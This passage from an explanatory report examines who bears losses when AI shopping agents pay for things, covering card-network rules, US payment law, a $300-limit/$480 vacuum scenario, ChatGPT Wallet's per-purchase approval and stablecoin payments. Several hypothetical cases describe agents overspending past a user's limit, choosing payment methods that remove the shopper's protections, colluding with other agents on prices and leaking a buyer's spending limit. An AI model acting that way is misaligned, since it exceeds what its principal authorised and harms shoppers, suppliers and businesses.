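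EMVCo, the card-payment standards body, has also set up a task force on agents' payments. Suresh reports that no liability shift for agents exists yet, and thinks only the card networks can close that gap at scale. Wagman is more doubtful about private rules, because each company drafting them would prefer the loss to fall on another. The liability shift for chip cards shows that networks can impose losses on reluctant members, but it moved losses between banks and merchants that were already in the system, whereas agent providers are newer and the networks want their business.

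Other industry projects deal mainly with identity and permission. Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. Adams (2026) also reports, in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, that about two dozen firms, including both networks, have joined another group to standardise authorisation and risk management. Better identification would help a bank prove which agent made a purchase, but it would not determine who pays when an authorised agent buys the wrong thing.

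### What American law adds

Network rules operate alongside the law, which treats credit cards, debit cards and business transfers differently.

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, covers consumers' credit cards. A payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct would lead a reasonable outsider to believe that the agent is allowed to act. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. The cardholder can also dispute goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The issuer must credit the account if a reasonable investigation supports the claim, and in practice the merchant bears the loss.

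Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It protects consumers less in this situation. If a consumer gives an agent the means to pay, the law presumes that its payments are authorised, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. In an example from FBT Gibbons, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The payment may count as authorised, and the consumer would then lose the usual right to dispute it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes both regulations, has not addressed the point directly.

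Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs wire transfers and businesses' payment orders. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a signature. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment order, even if nobody at the company authorised it. The buyer in the server purchase would be unlikely to recover a $16,000 transfer from its bank, because the agent would have used the correct credentials.

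All three rules mainly govern disputes between a customer and a bank. None covers what the provider owes the customer when the provider's agent exceeds a limit. Goodwin expects courts to decide such cases one by one under general principles of agency and contract, looking at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

### A $300 limit and a $480 purchase

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy a vacuum cleaner for no more than $300, and the agent pays $480. The merchant did not know about the limit, sent what the agent ordered and does not take returns. The table shows who would probably bear the extra $180.

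| Rule | Who probably bears the $180 | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Visa, if the limit is attached to the payment | Nobody, because the network can stop the purchase | Whether a limit given in conversation always reaches the network |
| Visa, if the control fails | The cardholder at first | Whether zero liability applies, and whether the provider has to repay the cardholder |
| Mastercard | No public rule for agents decides it | Which of the ordinary dispute categories would fit, if any |
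| American Express | American Express, if the agent is registered and the purchase qualifies | Whether the merchant has to contribute |
| Regulation Z (credit card) | The cardholder, if the agent had apparent authority | How courts will apply apparent authority to software |
| Regulation E (debit card) | The consumer | Whether regulators will treat a broken limit differently |
| UCC Article 4A (if the buyer is a business paying by bank transfer) | The business, if its bank followed the agreed procedure | Whether the business can recover from the provider |

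Ideally, the payment never goes through. Visa's *Security and Trust* gives the example of a shopper who says "don't spend over 100 USD" and states that Visa's network checks each agent's purchase in real time. Such a limit works like the spending check that would have stopped the server order, but only if the agent's software turns the shopper's sentence into the correct figure and the network receives it. If the agent recorded $500 instead of $300, the network would approve the $480 payment.

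The shopper could prove the mistake with a signed mandate that recorded the $300 limit, but that alone would not decide who bears the loss. Under Regulation Z, the shopper would have to argue that the agent lacked even apparent authority, and if that succeeded, would owe at most $50 of the $480. Keeping the vacuum cleaner would weaken the case, because use is legally unauthorised only if the cardholder also received no benefit from it. If the shopper sent it back, the dispute might instead be about goods the shopper did not accept, and the merchant could then lose the entire $480 for a mistake it could not have detected.

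No dispute category fits this case, because the shopper appointed the agent and the vacuum cleaner arrived in good condition. TinyFish found no code for agents' errors in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides, and no place in a dispute file for the shopper's instruction or the agent's interpretation of it. *Agentic Commerce*, by Chargebacks911, a company that handles disputes for merchants, traces the categories to the 1970s, when a purchase that was authorised and delivered but still wrong was not an obvious problem.

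Shoppers can exploit the same uncertainty. Someone who regrets buying a $480 vacuum cleaner could falsely claim to have set the agent a $300 limit. Suresh warns merchants about false claims that "my agent went rogue", and says that card issuers tend to side with the cardholder when nobody can produce a record. If such claims succeed often enough, merchants will have a reason to refuse agents.

Banks may also refuse purchases by agents. When a card issuer would bear the loss from fraud, it looks for signs that a real person is present. An agent runs in a data centre, does not type or move a mouse, and can't receive a code by text message. FBT Gibbons explains that the issuer's system may therefore demand proof that the agent cannot give, and the purchase fails. Liability then leads the bank to block legitimate agents as well as dangerous ones. A rule that made banks pay for agents' errors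 but didn't give them the limit the shopper set could increase these refusals without reducing errors.

### Approving each purchase, or only the instruction

OpenAI has avoided much of the uncertainty by asking the shopper to approve every payment. It announced ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November, in partnership with American Express, Mastercard and Visa (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). It is available first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, through their dots assistants.

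Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes how a purchase works. The shopper adds a card once. Before each purchase, the shopper reviews the items, the total and the selected card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The approval creates a record of what the shopper authorised. The card network then supplies a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details.

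In the vacuum cleaner case, the shopper would see $480 on the screen before paying and could refuse if they noticed it. After approving the purchase, they would find it hard to argue that the agent had overspent. If approval takes 30 seconds, it costs a person who values an hour at $15 about 13 cents, compared with an expected loss of $3.60. This makes the shopper a plausible least-cost avoider, as long as they read the total.

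The wallet keeps the card's protection for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, and leaves returns to the merchant. It adds no protection against an agent's poor judgement. OpenAI's terms for dots already make subscribers responsible for what the assistants buy, so the approval record mostly helps OpenAI and the merchant.

The approval step may not last. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchasing over time. Wagman calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button". Once shoppers approve only the instruction, nobody will see the $480 total before the payment, and the table's unsettled rows will matter. OpenAI takes no share of wallet purchases at launch. If it later earns a commission, it will also gain a little from each overpriced purchase,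 and a rule that makes it pay for broken limits would become more important.

Christopher Waller, the Federal Reserve governor who oversees the central bank's payment operations, made a similar point about timing. In a speech at the Sibos banking conference in Miami on 29 September 2026, he said that agents could significantly reshape commerce and payments. But he considered trust on authentication, liability and fraud critical before more autonomous transactions become widespread, according to webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026). The order affects incentives, because if companies first build systems that assume the customer pays, they will have little reason to add checks that a later rule would have justified.

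Waller also suggested that agents may suit purchases between businesses because explicit rules tend to govern those purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (2026). A procurement department usually has written limits and approved suppliers, which software can check more easily than a family's wishes for a holiday. Yet the server buyer had an explicit limit, and its agent still used an outdated one. Businesses also lack most of the protection that consumers have. Regulation E does not cover their accounts, and Article 4A can leave them with the loss. Because a business is less likely to get a refund if something goes wrong, it has more reason than a consumer to build its own checks.

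### What a refund cannot repair

A chargeback is enforceable because Visa's rules govern the financial institutions in its system, and those institutions bind merchants and cardholders through their own contracts. A supplier that an agent finds on the open web and pays by bank transfer has not accepted any such rules. In Britain, the scam rule covers bank transfers because a regulator imposed it on payment firms. But it only covers fraud against consumers, so a company whose agent overpaid an honest supplier could not use it. The Treasury has consulted on liability for agents' payments.

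Some payment systems don't offer chargebacks. The x402 protocol, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an agent pay a website automatically in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. The payment settles at once, and FBT Gibbons points out that nobody has a right to reverse it. Stablecoin issuers can often freeze the tokens, but they usually do so only when a court or the police ask. If agents can choose how to pay, a merchant that wants to avoid chargebacks could offer a discount for stablecoins, and an agent told to find the lowest price might accept. The shopper would then lose chargeback protection without having decided to give it up. A provider could prevent this by letting its agent use only payment methods that the shopper has approved.

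A chargeback also returns only the price. If the supplier's servers came with telephone support instead of an engineer's visit, and a breakdown then took the buyer's website down for two days, the lost sales might far exceed $16,000. The buyer would have to claim those losses under its contract, which may cap damages.

Collusion fits the card model even less. In the buyers' cartel that PYMNTS describes, purchasing agents agree on a maximum price. The suppliers they harm receive payments rather than make them, so they have nothing to reverse. When sellers' agents collude to keep prices high, each customer receives the goods at the agreed price and probably doesn't know it was too high. Nobody files a dispute, so the chargeback rates that acquirers use to spot dishonest merchants stay normal.

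Making companies return the gains would not deter such conduct either, because many cartels escape detection. Suppose sellers' agents raise their companies' profits by $1 million, and an authority has a one in five chance of finding out. If the companies only have to repay the $1 million, the expected cost is $200,000 and ignoring the agents' conduct remains profitable. The companies would have a financial reason to stop it only if the penalty exceeded $5 million. In the United States, private claimants can recover three times their loss, which in this example brings the expected cost to $600,000. Government fines can raise the expected cost further, but only if there was an unlawful agreement.

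A refund can't undo a leak of information either, and damages are a weak substitute. If the server buyer's agent revealed its spending limit, the buyer would struggle to prove what price the supplier would otherwise have accepted. A court might therefore award little or nothing, so the prospect of paying would not worry anyone much. Tokens such as those in ChatGPT Wallet protect card numbers by keeping them from the agent. A buyer can protect its spending limit the same way, by keeping it in the purchasing system and telling the agent only whether a particular order would pass.
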